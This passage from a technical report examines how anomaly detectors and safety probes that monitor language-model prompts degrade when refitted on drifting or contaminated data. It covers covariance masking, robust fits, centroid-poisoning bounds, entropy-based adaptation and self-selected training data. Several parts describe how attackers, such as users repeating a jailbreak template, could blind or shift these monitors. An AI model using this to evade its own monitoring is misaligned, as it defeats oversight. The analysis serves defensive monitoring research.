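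| Share of anomalies | Distance if only μ is refitted | Distance if μ and Σ are refitted | Highest possible distance for any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Refitting the covariance causes nearly all of the damage. If only the mean is refitted, the cluster stays at a distance of 8 even when it makes up a fifth of the data. But a harmless new cluster, such as prompts in Swahili, would stay just as far away, so refitting only the mean loses most of the benefit of refitting.

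Masking also depends on how the anomalies are arranged and how many there are. If the 5% consists of ten clusters of 0.5% each, in unrelated directions, each cluster stays about 8.1 from the mean, compared with 4.0 if they all form one cluster. The 300 malware requests in a million prompts from the Vietnamese example would reduce their own distance only from 10 to 9.85.

The effect appears in real data too. In *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) analysed 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines, while one based on an outlier-resistant fit made seven stand out clearly. *IMPACT* (2026) reports a similar failure in detectors for time series, such as sensor readings. When 2% to 10% of the supposedly normal training data were anomalies, the detectors learned to accept later anomalies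 that resembled them.

### The same refit in 4,096 dimensions

Masking is worse in language models because their activations have so many entries. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 per token. Under the Gaussian assumption, the squared distance of a benign case is the sum of 4,096 squared random values, so it averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. At 1% contamination, the position of the cluster's centre can add at most 99 to the squared distance, however far away the centre was before the refit, which is only slightly more than one standard deviation of the benign scores.

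In this setting, the harm a refit does depends on how common anomalies are in the new data. Before the refit, a cluster at D = 30 adds 900 to the score, about ten standard deviations, and a threshold that flags 1% of benign cases catches practically all of it. After a refit on data with 1% anomalies, the cluster adds 89, and a threshold set the same way catches about 9% of it. With only 300 anomalies in a million cases, the cluster would still add about 708 after the refit, and the detector would still catch it.

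Using fewer directions makes anomalies easier to detect, provided that those directions include the one in which the anomalies differ. With 50 directions, the benign standard deviation is 10, so a cluster that adds 89 is still easy to see. Johnston and colleagues tried a version that used only the directions in which activations vary most, but anomalies may differ in other directions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next and reports that the most informative anomalies appear where normal processing varies little.

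That detector uses a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each entry separately and ignores correlations between entries. This can limit masking. If the cluster at D = 30 differs a little in all 4,096 entries, 1% contamination raises each entry's variance by only 0.2%, and the cluster still adds about 880. If the cluster differs in a single entry, the diagonal version protects no better than the full one. Ignoring correlations also discards any information they carry, which may matter more than masking when the data are clean.

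### Fits that leave out the most extreme cases

The standard statistical remedy for masking is to fit μ and Σ to only part of the data. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, looks for the h cases out of n whose covariance has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume the cases occupy, so these h cases are the most compact subset. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm starts from a small random subset, fits μ and Σ to it, ranks all cases by distance, keeps the h nearest and fits again. Hubert and colleagues give a theorem that the determinant can't rise from one round to the next. The algorithm repeats this from many starting subsets and keeps the result with the smallest determinant.

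Repeated trimming can undo the masking in the example above. Suppose the operator refits on everything, keeps the 75% of cases with the lowest scores, and refits on those. The first fit gives the cluster at D = 30 only 89 extra points, but that is enough for trimming to remove about 62% of it. The remaining anomalies stretch the covariance less, so the second fit gives the cluster about 161 extra points, the third about 340, and the fourth nearly all of the original 900. As *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) explains, cases outside the chosen subset no longer affect the distances, so extreme outliers can't mask milder ones.

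The breakdown point of such a method is the smallest share of cases that would have to be replaced with arbitrary values to make its estimate useless. For an ordinary mean, one case is enough, because a single extreme value can move it anywhere. For the MCD, the breakdown point is close to 50% if it keeps half of the data and 25% if it keeps three quarters. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that 50% is the limit for every estimator that, like the MCD, gives equivalent results after the data are rotated or rescaled. If more than half of the cases are outliers, the data alone can't show which group is normal.

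Robust estimates are less precise. In ten dimensions, an MCD that keeps half of the data estimates variances about as precisely as an ordinary fit to 20% as many cases. A final step that adds back the cases close to the robust fit raises this to 82%. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five cases per dimension, which means more than 20,000 activations for Llama 3 8B. Traffic can supply that many, but the standard algorithms become slower and less robust as the number of dimensions increases. A modified version adds a fixed matrix to the covariance to keep it stable, and it performed well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions.

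A robust fit may also leave out benign drift that the operator wanted to include. If Vietnamese prompts make up 5% of traffic and form their own cluster, trimming removes them like any other unusual minority. The refitted detector would keep flagging them until they became too common to be trimmed. The operator could instead check a few of them and add them deliberately, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili.

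### Tight clusters and common clusters

A breakdown point of 50% means that anomalies making up less than half of the data can't push the estimate arbitrarily far, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will find them. Vakili and Schmitt (2013), in *Finding Multivariate Outliers With FastPCS*, generated 70 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and 30 from a tighter cluster some distance away. They ran the standard MCD algorithm with h = 51, so it could have chosen a subset without any outliers. Instead, it chose a mixture of the two groups, and the resulting ellipse matched neither.

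The MCD can select a tight cluster of outliers because the cluster takes up so little volume. Suppose that 30 of 100 points in ten dimensions are identical and lie at distance 10 from the mean of the other 70, which are Gaussian. A subset with all 30 identical points and 21 normal ones has about 41% of the normal variance in nine of the ten directions, because the identical points add none there. In the tenth direction, towards the cluster, the variance is about 25 times normal. The product of these variances, the determinant, is about 0.008, compared with about 0.09 for the most compact 51 of the normal points. The MCD therefore selects the contaminated subset, even though most of the points in it are outliers.

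In Vakili and Schmitt's simulations, which had between 4 and 16 dimensions, the MCD began to fail at 20% contamination when the outliers sat at a single point, except in four dimensions. When the outliers had the same spread as the normal data, all four methods tested could handle up to 30% contamination in eight dimensions. With 30% contamination at a single point and eight or more dimensions, only Vakili and Schmitt's own method, FastPCS, still found the outliers reliably. FastPCS looks for a subset of the data that stays together when projected onto many different lines, a criterion that depends less on how compact the outliers are.

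Vakili and Schmitt also tested the four methods on data from 103 concrete mixes, 25 of which came from a later batch that differed clearly from the rest. All four methods separated the batches in the original data. When the researchers moved the later batch halfway towards the earlier one, the MCD no longer flagged it adequately, although the squared distance from its nearest member to the earlier batch was still more than 190. When they instead added 25 further outliers to the original data, the MCD selected a subset made up mostly of outliers. FastPCS succeeded in every version, but all four methods become impractical much above 25 dimensions.

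Tight clusters are more dangerous in 4,096 dimensions, even when they are rare. If 1% of the activations are identical, the limit of (1 − e)/e caps their scores at 99 after an ordinary refit. A typical normal case scores about 4,100 because it varies randomly in every direction. The identical cases therefore look the most normal, and trimming the highest scores removes only normal cases. Many users copying the same jailbreak template could plausibly produce a nearly identical cluster like this. Removing near-duplicates before the fit would help, as would investigating groups of cases with scores that are far too low.

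### Estimating or removing the contamination

Other methods try to identify the anomalies in the fitting data and treat them differently. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) singles out a method by Qiu and colleagues that uses separate training objectives for suspected normal and suspected anomalous cases. *IMPACT* estimates how each training case influences the detector, relabels the suspicious ones as anomalies and trains on them. On some datasets, its accuracy rose with contamination because it had more anomalies to learn from. But it was designed for settings where some anomalies are already labelled.

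Many of these methods need the contamination share as an input, but operators often don't know it. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case and rebuilds it, for only ten rounds. After each round, they measure how closely the rebuilt case matches the original. They discard cases whose match changes unusually between rounds, assuming that anomalies are sparse and harder to rebuild consistently. Detectors trained on the remaining data improved by an average of 11.2% in F1, a measure that combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of flags that are correct.

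The method has no stated breakdown point. Masakuna and colleagues tested contamination of up to 41% on heart recordings and found that cleaning stopped working well when anomalies were too common. The method also discards cases from data that contain no anomalies. The researchers report that it kept at least 90% of normal cases. Losing 10% of a million prompts would mean discarding 100,000 harmless prompts to remove at most 300 harmful ones. The discarded prompts would probably include many in new languages and on new topics, which were the reason for the refit.

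*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) corrects the scores of a detector that has already been trained on contaminated data. It combines each score with separate evidence, for example from a large model trained on images and text or from knowledge of the field. The method doesn't require access to the training data or knowledge of how much of it was contaminated. Its value depends on whether the separate evidence can identify the anomalies that the detector has learned to treat as normal.

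### Moving the centre a little at a time

So far, the operator has refitted the detector on a batch that already contained the anomalies. Many detectors update continuously, and some learn only from cases they have just accepted as normal. This restriction keeps out a distant cluster of anomalies, but an attacker can gradually shift the model of normal by sending cases that are barely acceptable.

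Researchers first studied this problem in network security. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined a detector that learns the main patterns of traffic in backbone networks and flags departures from them. It tested three ways of poisoning the detector's training data and found that attackers could substantially improve their chances of evasion. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that moderate amounts of added data were enough to do this, but that poisoning had little effect on a version Rubinstein and colleagues built with robust statistics.

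Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attack can go. Their detector stores only the mean of past cases, called the centroid, and flags anything more than a fixed radius r away. It updates the mean with each case it accepts. They assume the attacker knows the detector and its current state, and can add data but not change existing data. The attacker's best move is to place each new case at the edge of the accepted region, toward the case it eventually wants to get through.

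If the detector stores n cases and replaces an old one each time, every hostile case moves the centroid by r/n, so i hostile cases move it i/n radii. If the detector keeps every case, the kth hostile case moves the centroid by only r/(n + k), because the stored data keep growing, and i hostile cases move it at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. The attacker then needs at least n(e^D − 1) cases to move the centroid D radii, where e is now the base of the natural logarithm.

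| Movement of the centroid | Cases needed, fixed window of 1,000 | Cases needed, all data kept from a start of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 radii | 58 | 60 |
| 0.179 radii | 179 | 196 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Keeping all data makes a distant attack much harder, because moving the centroid three radii then takes at least about 19,000 cases instead of 3,000. But it gives almost no extra protection against a nearby attack. The first two rows show the smallest and largest movements that would have let through one of the 20 kinds of web attack in Kloft and Laskov's data. When they simulated attacks on a detector with a window of 250 real web requests, the attacker never had to send more than 35% of 250 requests.

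Long memory helps more once the detector has been running for a while. With 100,000 honest cases already stored, moving the centroid 0.179 radii takes about 19,600 hostile cases. But harmless changes also move the centroid more slowly. If all honest traffic shifts to a new average, a detector with a window of 1,000 has caught up after 1,000 cases, while a detector that keeps everything needs 100,000 new cases to get halfway. Discarding old data lets the detector adapt but also exposes it to attack, because both depend on how much weight a new case gets.

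Kloft and Laskov also tested dropping the stored case most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety and might seem to avoid this trade-off. The centroid still moved in proportion to the number of hostile cases, and it moved faster as the number of dimensions grew. In high dimensions, this rule was less secure than dropping a stored case at random.

### Limits on hostile traffic and halted updates

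These figures assume that every new case comes from the attacker. On a busy service, honest cases arrive too and pull the centroid back. Suppose a share v of the traffic is hostile and the centroid is D radii from its original position. An average hostile case moves it forward by 1/n of a radius, and an average honest case moves it back by D/n. The two balance when v = (1 − v)D, which gives a ceiling of

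D = v / (1 − v)

on the expected movement, no matter how long the attack lasts. At a hostile share of 1% the ceiling is about 0.01 radii, and at 5% it is about 0.05. Moving the centroid by three radii would take a hostile share of 75%. The window size doesn't appear in the formula, so a shorter window lets the attacker reach the ceiling sooner without raising it. A short window is still easier to fill with hostile cases in a brief burst.

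For the 20 web attacks, the share of traffic the attacker needed to control ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov checked the highest figure by simulation, and the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%. Supplying that much of a large service's traffic would be expensive, but a small service or a detector that updates separately for each customer might have much less legitimate traffic to hold its centroid in place.

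The ceiling depends on the detector continuing to learn from honest cases. As the centroid moves, some of them fall outside the accepted region, so the detector rejects them and they stop pulling it back. The attack can then speed up. Kloft and Laskov's protection is to watch the false-positive rate, and if it passes a limit α, to stop updating and restore an earlier safe version. The ceiling then becomes

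D = (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With 5% hostile traffic and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if every honest case were accepted. In their experiments, the detector started with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless halts. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest storing new data for, say, 24 hours before using it for an update, which would also give an operator time to look at it.

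The analysis assumes that honest traffic never changes, which is not true of a service that needs adaptation. Launching the service in Vietnamese, for example, would raise the false-positive rate on live traffic, so the rule would stop updates just when the detector needed one. An operator could instead measure the rate on stored benign prompts. That rate would rise only if an update had moved the model away from prompts known to be harmless, though a large harmless change in traffic could also cause this.

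Monitoring for a rising false-positive rate also won't detect masking in which anomalies stretch the covariance. Kloft and Laskov's detector has a fixed radius and no covariance to refit. In a Mahalanobis detector, however, a stretched covariance slightly lowers the scores of benign cases too, so false positives stay level or fall while the anomalies go undetected. The operator would have to compare the old and new covariance directly, or re-score a canary set that contains anomalies of the same kind.

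## Updating a detector's weights on incoming data

An operator who refits μ and Σ can inspect the result, because that model of normal is a list of averages and variances. Many detectors, such as autoencoders and neural classifiers, have no such list. They store what they have learned in their weights, and the operator updates them by training them further on incoming data. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) survey more than 400 papers on this kind of test-time adaptation and trace the research back to about 2020. Most of the methods they cover assume that the inputs have changed but the right answer for each input has not.

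Training without labels has to reduce a loss that depends only on the inputs. For autoencoder detectors this is usually the reconstruction error, and for classifiers it is usually the entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty. Reducing either loss can make an anomaly in the new data harder to detect.

### Lowering the reconstruction error

An autoencoder's anomaly score is the squared difference between a case and the version it rebuilds from a compressed copy. To update the detector, the operator trains it on batches of new cases. The training loss is the average anomaly score in a batch, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce it. If a batch contains an anomaly, the update therefore tends to lower the anomaly's score, along with the scores of later cases that resemble it.

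Squaring the errors gives anomalies a disproportionate influence on training. Suppose normal cases have an average squared error of 1 and anomalies have one of 100. In a batch of 1,000 cases with ten anomalies, the anomalies contribute 1,000 to the total and the normal cases contribute 990, so about half of the error that training could remove comes from 1% of the data.

Whether the network learns to rebuild the anomalies also depends on its capacity. Take an autoencoder that can store only one direction. Normal cases vary along one line with a standard deviation of 1, and a share e of the data lies at distance D in a perpendicular direction. If the network stores the normal direction, its average error is eD². If it stores the anomalous direction, its average error is 1 − e. Training to the lowest error therefore switches to the anomalies when

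e > 1 / (1 + D²)

Anomalies must make up 10% of the data to cause the switch if they are 3 standard deviations away, but only about 1% if they are 10 away. The 300 malware prompts in a million from the Vietnamese example would have to be about 58 standard deviations away to cause it. A larger network is less protected, since it can learn the anomalous direction without giving up the normal one. An online update takes only a small step per batch, so it may stop well short of the lowest error.

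### Lowering the entropy of predictions

A classifier gives each possible class a probability p, and the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the classes. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% have an entropy of 1.03, and probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have one of 0.39. Training a classifier to reduce entropy makes it more confident in the class it already prefers.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version of this method. Its image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal values by a mean and standard deviation and then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent discards the stored means and standard deviations and computes new ones from each batch. After making its predictions, it adjusts the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the predictions' average entropy.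 The adjusted scales and shifts take effect from the next batch.

Adjusting a model on a single prediction can simply put all the probability on the top class, which is useless. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting parameters that every image in the batch shares. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, their method cut error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Updating only the means and standard deviations cut it to 17.3%. But when they moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the method raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. These tests contained only classes the model had been trained to recognise.

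An image from an unknown class often gets middling probabilities for several classes, which a detector can use to flag it. Reducing entropy removes this sign by making predictions more confident. With two classes, if p is the probability of the preferred class and s = log(p / (1 − p)) is its score before conversion to a probability, reducing entropy raises s with a gradient of size s × p(1 − p). This gradient peaks at about 0.22 when p is 82% and falls to 0.045 when p is 99%, so it is almost five times as large for a moderately unsure prediction as for a nearly certain one.

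### Unknown classes in the stream

Researchers study this problem as open-set test-time adaptation, in which the incoming data mixes known classes with classes missing from the training data. Hu, Bian and colleagues tested it on corrupted photographs (*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026). Dong, Chatzi and Fink used video and audio of people, animals and cartoon characters performing actions such as eating or running (*Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*, 2025). The table compares a frozen classifier with the same classifier after adaptation with TENT.

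| Test | Accuracy on known classes, frozen → TENT | AUROC for unknown classes, frozen → TENT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, photographs | 81.7% → 79.1% | 0.779 → 0.678 |
| CIFAR-100-C, photographs | 53.3% → 50.2% | 0.606 → 0.594 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, photographs | 22.4% → 25.5% | 0.481 → 0.522 |
| Kinetics-100-C, corrupted video and audio | 53.0% → 61.9% | 0.648 → 0.544 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, a change of kitchen | 50.0% → 47.1% | 0.659 → 0.519 |
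| HAC, a change between people, animals and cartoons | 56.4% → 59.1% | 0.567 → 0.598 |
| HAC, after ten passes over the data | 56.4% → 56.1% | 0.567 → 0.478 |

Kinetics-100-C is the most worrying case for an operator because the update looked like a success. Accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points, but the classifier became little better than chance at telling unknown classes from known ones. On HAC, one pass over the data slightly improved detection of unknown classes, but ten passes made it worse than chance. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, by contrast, accuracy and detection both improved slightly, though detection stayed close to chance.

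Hu and colleagues also ran a version that recomputed the means and standard deviations but skipped the entropy step. On CIFAR-10-C, this raised accuracy to 84.2% and AUROC to 0.804. This version beat both the frozen model and TENT on both measures in all three photograph tests in the table. The new normalisation therefore helped, and the entropy step caused the damage.

Dong and colleagues measured the gap in average entropy between unknown and known classes. Detection was better when the gap was larger, and TENT failed to widen it because it lowered entropy for every prediction. Their own method lowers entropy only for predictions whose entropy is below a cut-off and raises it for those above, giving almost no weight to predictions near the cut-off. On Kinetics-100-C, this kept accuracy at 63.9% and raised AUROC to 0.822. Hu and colleagues divide predictions in a similar way but also measure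 how closely each image resembles the known classes. Their method had an AUROC of 0.962 on CIFAR-10-C, but only 0.529 with a different network on Tiny-ImageNet-C, compared with 0.527 for TENT.

Unknown classes were much more common in these tests than harmful prompts are in most traffic. Dong and colleagues tried proportions between 20% and 80% of each batch.

Harmful prompts are rare, which creates a further problem for a two-class safety probe. If 999 of 1,000 prompts are benign, the probe can bring average entropy close to zero by scoring every prompt as almost certainly benign. Sharing parameters across the batch doesn't prevent this, because nearly the whole batch belongs to one class. An update would push a harmful prompt's score from 30% towards zero along with the rest. Both open-set methods add a term that rewards variety in the batch's average prediction. For a two-class probe,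 that term is highest when the average prediction is 50% harmful, so it would push the probe towards flagging benign prompts. These consequences follow from the formulas, and neither study tested them on a language model.

### Inputs that share a batch

Adapting on batches also lets one user's input affect the results for other users. In TENT, this happens even before any weights change, because every image in a batch helps to set the means and standard deviations.

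Suppose an internal value normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a batch holds 64 images, the size Wang and colleagues used for their largest dataset. If someone submits an image whose value is 20, the batch mean rises to 0.31 and the standard deviation to 2.67. The model then shrinks the variation among the other 63 images to 37% of its usual size. Someone who could craft such an image might change the predictions for everyone else in the batch.

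Large language models normally rescale each token separately, so a probe on their activations avoids this problem. But the probe's weights would still carry over from one batch to the next, so a user who sends many hostile prompts could influence how it later scores other people's prompts, much as hostile cases can move a centroid. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce the influence of each prompt, but they also make the probe slower to adapt to benign drift.

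### Training only on data known to be normal

*When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether avoiding contamination by updating only on normal data makes updates safe. The study used autoencoders that look for anomalies in time series, on nine benchmark families with data from water treatment, servers, spacecraft, machinery and body sensors. Each family was tested with every combination of four optimiser settings, which control how training changes the weights, and five random starts, giving 180 cells in total.

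In every cell, they compared three detectors that started from the same weights:

- The frozen detector never changed.
- The practical detector trained on points whose scores fell below the 95th percentile of scores on earlier normal data.
- The oracle detector trained on every point that the benchmark labels normal, and on no others. An operator couldn't build it, because it needs the labels.

The data arrived in windows of 12 time points. Both updating detectors scored each window before training on it, so the training could not lower that window's score.

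Mao and colleagues measured detection by AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are anomalies, and recall is the true-positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores roughly the share of anomalies in the data. When anomalies are rare, false alarms lower AUPRC more than they lower AUROC. An AUPRC gain of more than 0.005 over the frozen detector counted as clear.

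The oracle gained clearly in 90 of the 180 cells. The practical detector also gained clearly in 27 of those 90 but not in the other 63, and it never did so in a cell where the oracle did not. The oracle's effect ranged from −0.217 to +0.584, with a median of 0.003.

| Benchmark | Type of data | Oracle's mean change in AUPRC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECCO | Water treatment | +0.447 | +0.123 to +0.584 |
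| PUMP | Water treatment | +0.328 | +0.250 to +0.413 |
| PSM | Servers | +0.124 | −0.023 to +0.247 |
| SWAT | Water treatment | +0.122 | +0.072 to +0.150 |
| SMD | Servers | +0.021 | 0.000 to +0.061 |
| MSL | Spacecraft | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| SMAP | Spacecraft | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| Genesis | Machinery | −0.002 | −0.007 to 0.000 |
| Daphnet | Body sensors | −0.088 | −0.217 to 0.000 |

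The results depended far more on the dataset than on the optimiser settings or the random start. On GECCO and PUMP, all 20 combinations of settings and start gained, and on Daphnet none did. The 180 cells are therefore closer to nine independent results than to 180. When Mao and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval was 12% to 60% for the share of cells that only the oracle improved, and 19% to 81% for the share that neither detector improved.

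The pattern was similar with two other kinds of reconstruction network, whether all the weights were updated or only the decoder's. Practical updates had a clear advantage in 4% to 18% of cells, and neither detector had a clear advantage in 55% to 81%.

The 63 cells that only the oracle improved point to a problem with the choice of training data, but not necessarily to contamination. The practical rule can admit low-scoring anomalies, but it can also exclude normal points that now score high because of drift, which a drifting detector most needs to learn from. The oracle corrects both mistakes, so its improvements could come from fixing either one or both.

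In a separate test of mild contamination on 45 of the cells, Mao and colleagues relabelled a tenth of the anomalous points as normal so that the oracle trained on them too. The outcome stayed in the same category in 40 of those cells. The relabelled anomalies made up less than 4% of the oracle's training data, so the result doesn't show that heavier contamination is safe.

### Why a lower loss can worsen detection

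The oracle trained on no labelled anomalies, so the 90 cells where it brought no clear gain need another explanation. As intended, the updates reduced reconstruction error on the normal training points in all 180 cells, but AUPRC fell in 75 of them.

A detector needs anomalies to score higher than normal cases, but the reconstruction loss doesn't enforce this. Suppose a difficult normal case scores 4 and an anomaly scores 5. Training on data with no anomalies might lower the normal case's score to 3, but because the same weights also reconstruct the anomaly, its score might fall to 2. The detector would then reconstruct both cases better but rank them in the wrong order.

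Mao and colleagues found that updating the detector's weights improved detection on the PUMP dataset but worsened it on Daphnet. On PUMP, the update sharply lowered the scores of high-scoring normal points and mostly preserved those of low-scoring anomalies. On Daphnet, it also substantially lowered the anomalies' scores.

For every cell, they paired the highest-scoring 15% of normal points with the lowest-scoring 30% of anomalies and counted how many pairs the update put into the right order. Across cells, this count had a rank correlation of 0.745 with the change in AUPRC, compared with 0.605 for the fall in training loss (interval −0.020 to 0.811). But the pair count mostly distinguished one dataset from another. Within a dataset, its correlation was only 0.106, so it helps little in choosing between two optimiser settings. It also requires labelled anomalies, such as a canary set.

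The training loss normally falls when an update works, but it also falls when the detector is learning to reconstruct the anomalies it should flag. An operator who watches the loss therefore learns very little about an update's risk.

### Choosing the training cases

*When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim et al., 2024) proposed M2N2 for time series whose normal behaviour changes. M2N2 subtracts a running estimate of the trend, then updates all of the detector's weights on cases that score below the threshold. Subtracting the trend can remove a slow rise or fall in a sensor's readings before they reach the network.

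M2N2 ignores every case above the threshold, including the false alarms that adaptation should remove. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) try to recover these false alarms for training in *CANDI*. They first collect normal validation cases that the detector wrongly scores as anomalous. When a new case scores above the threshold, CANDI compares the autoencoder's compressed version of it with those known false alarms, using the Mahalanobis distance. If it is very close to one of them, CANDI treats the case as another false alarm and trains on it. CANDI also trains on cases below the threshold that resemble normal cases with middling scores.

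CANDI freezes the original autoencoder and trains only two small networks that it adds, one before the autoencoder and one after. The first adjusts new data to look more like the old data, and the second corrects the reconstruction.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on one water-treatment dataset and five servers, which they chose because their normal behaviour had clearly shifted. The table shows AUROC when the threshold flags 5% of normal validation data.

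| Data | Frozen | M2N2 | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment | 0.827 | 0.891 | 0.888 |
| Server 1-7 | 0.883 | 0.886 | 0.922 |
| Server 1-8 | 0.719 | 0.772 | 0.867 |
| Server 2-1 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.780 |
| Server 2-4 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.899 |
| Server 3-2 | 0.451 | 0.640 | 0.717 |

Both methods improved on the frozen detector everywhere. The paper's headline claim, a gain of up to 14% over M2N2 with less than 2% of the test data, combines figures from two versions of CANDI. On server 2-1, the full method scored 0.780 against M2N2's 0.683, a relative gain of 14%, but it trained on 48% of the test data. The version that used less than 2% scored 0.735.

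Limiting which weights could change sometimes helped CANDI use its riskier training cases. When Kim and colleagues kept the same selection rule but updated all the weights, AUROC on server 1-8 fell to 0.69, below the frozen detector's 0.72. They suggest that the update distorted the autoencoder's compressed representations, which the selection rule uses to compare cases. On servers 2-4 and 3-2, however, updating all the weights gave a slightly higher AUROC than the full CANDI method.

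Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, adapt an autoencoder for tabular data, such as medical measurements. Their method trains only on the cases it classifies as normal or anomalous with the most confidence. It lowers the reconstruction error of the supposed normal cases and raises that of the supposed anomalies. It also moves each supposed normal case closer to its three nearest neighbours among known normal cases, and moves each supposed anomaly further from its three nearest.

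Across 15 datasets, this method raised average AUROC from 0.783 without adaptation to 0.841. AUROC rose on 13 datasets, stayed the same on one and fell on one. Two simpler versions did worse than no adaptation, with an average AUROC of 0.643 when the comparison to nearest neighbours was removed and 0.659 when the earlier normal data wasn't kept. Huang and colleagues created the drift artificially, by training on one cluster of normal records and adding the other clusters at test time. Their method also processes the whole test set several times before it gives final scores, which an operator screening live traffic can't do.

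### Selecting data by the detector's own scores

All of these methods use the detector's scores to decide which cases to update it on. This is circular, since the operator is updating the detector because its scores have become unreliable.

If the old detector flags 240 of the 300 malware requests in the earlier example of a million prompts, training only on unflagged prompts keeps those 240 out of the update and reduces contamination by 80%. The 60 it misses still enter the update as normal data. Training lowers their scores further and may also lower the scores of similar requests just above the threshold. Some of the 240 could then fall below the threshold and enter the next update.

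The same rule also excludes the Vietnamese homework questions that the detector wrongly flags. The operator wanted the detector to learn from these questions, but the update trains it only on prompts that the old detector accepts.

The time-series results suggest that leaving useful normal data out of the updates can do more harm than letting anomalies in. Raising M2N2's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of normal validation data instead of 5% let more normal and anomalous data into the updates. This improved results on four of the six datasets and worsened them only on server 3-2. On server 1-8, for example, AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.837.

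Mao and colleagues tested this more directly with their own version of CANDI, which gained clearly in seven of 45 cells. Removing every case with a labelled anomaly from its training data produced a clear gain in only one more cell. Training on all the fully normal windows, including those the selection rule had skipped, produced a clear gain in 18 more. Contamination was therefore a small part of the problem in that experiment.

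CANDI's update on server 1-8 raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.867, even though the update's training data included 675 of the 943 anomalies in the test set, about 72%. Anomalies made up 3.5% of the training data and 4.0% of the test set, so CANDI's data selection had hardly filtered them out.

That average doesn't show whether the 675 became harder to detect than the rest. The cases that CANDI chose as likely false alarms give more reason for concern. On server 1-8, 11% of them were real anomalies, nearly three times the share in the test set. On server 2-1, 25% were, more than four times the test set's share. CANDI picks high-scoring cases that resemble harmless exceptions, and anomalies are common among high-scoring cases. A safety detector that used this rule would train on prompts that resemble known false alarms, such as ordinary security work, and attackers already have a reason to make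 their requests look like that.

Whether selection errors grow over time depends on the method. SAR, an image-classification method, reduces entropy only for confident predictions. In Dong and colleagues' tests on HAC, AUROC for unknown classes rose from 0.567 to 0.639 after one pass with SAR, but fell to 0.456 after ten. Their own method improved from 0.725 after one pass to 0.796 after ten. A self-selecting update tends to amplify the divisions it starts with. If most unknown cases begin on the right side of the cut-off, repeated updates can separate them better on average, while the few on the wrong side become harder to find.

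A confidence filter can also work on one dataset and fail on a similar one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates only on predictions with entropy below a fixed limit. Hu and colleagues tested EATA with photographs of house numbers as the unknown classes. It raised AUROC for these classes from 0.606 to 0.871 on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it from 0.779 to 0.554 on CIFAR-10-C.

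Huang and colleagues checked the labels their method assigned during its first four rounds on four datasets. Accuracy rose and fell but did not steadily decline, which is some evidence that errors don't always build up. But on one dataset of heart recordings, about a quarter of the cases treated as normal in the second round were anomalies. On a dataset of handwritten digits, 7% of the cases labeled as anomalies in the first round were anomalies, and none were in the next three rounds. The method was raising the scores of normal digits, yet its final AUROC on that dataset was 0.731, compared with 0.414 without adaptation.

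An operator can reduce the circularity by selecting data with a frozen copy of the detector. Hu and colleagues do this for part of their selection score, and CANDI's frozen autoencoder has a similar effect. A fully frozen selector would still let the same kinds of malware request into each update, but it would not add requests that the adapted detector had started to miss. It would also keep excluding the Vietnamese homework questions. To include those safely, the operator needs evidence other than the detector's score, such as a reviewer's labels for a sample of the flagged prompts.

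## Adapting feature dictionaries to new inputs

A reviewer can read the inputs that activate a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and often see what they have in common. An operator can therefore use an SAE to find out that a batch of unusual prompts is in Vietnamese, for example, which isn't possible with a single anomaly score. But an SAE depends on its training data as much as other detectors do, so operators also have to decide whether to update it when the data change.

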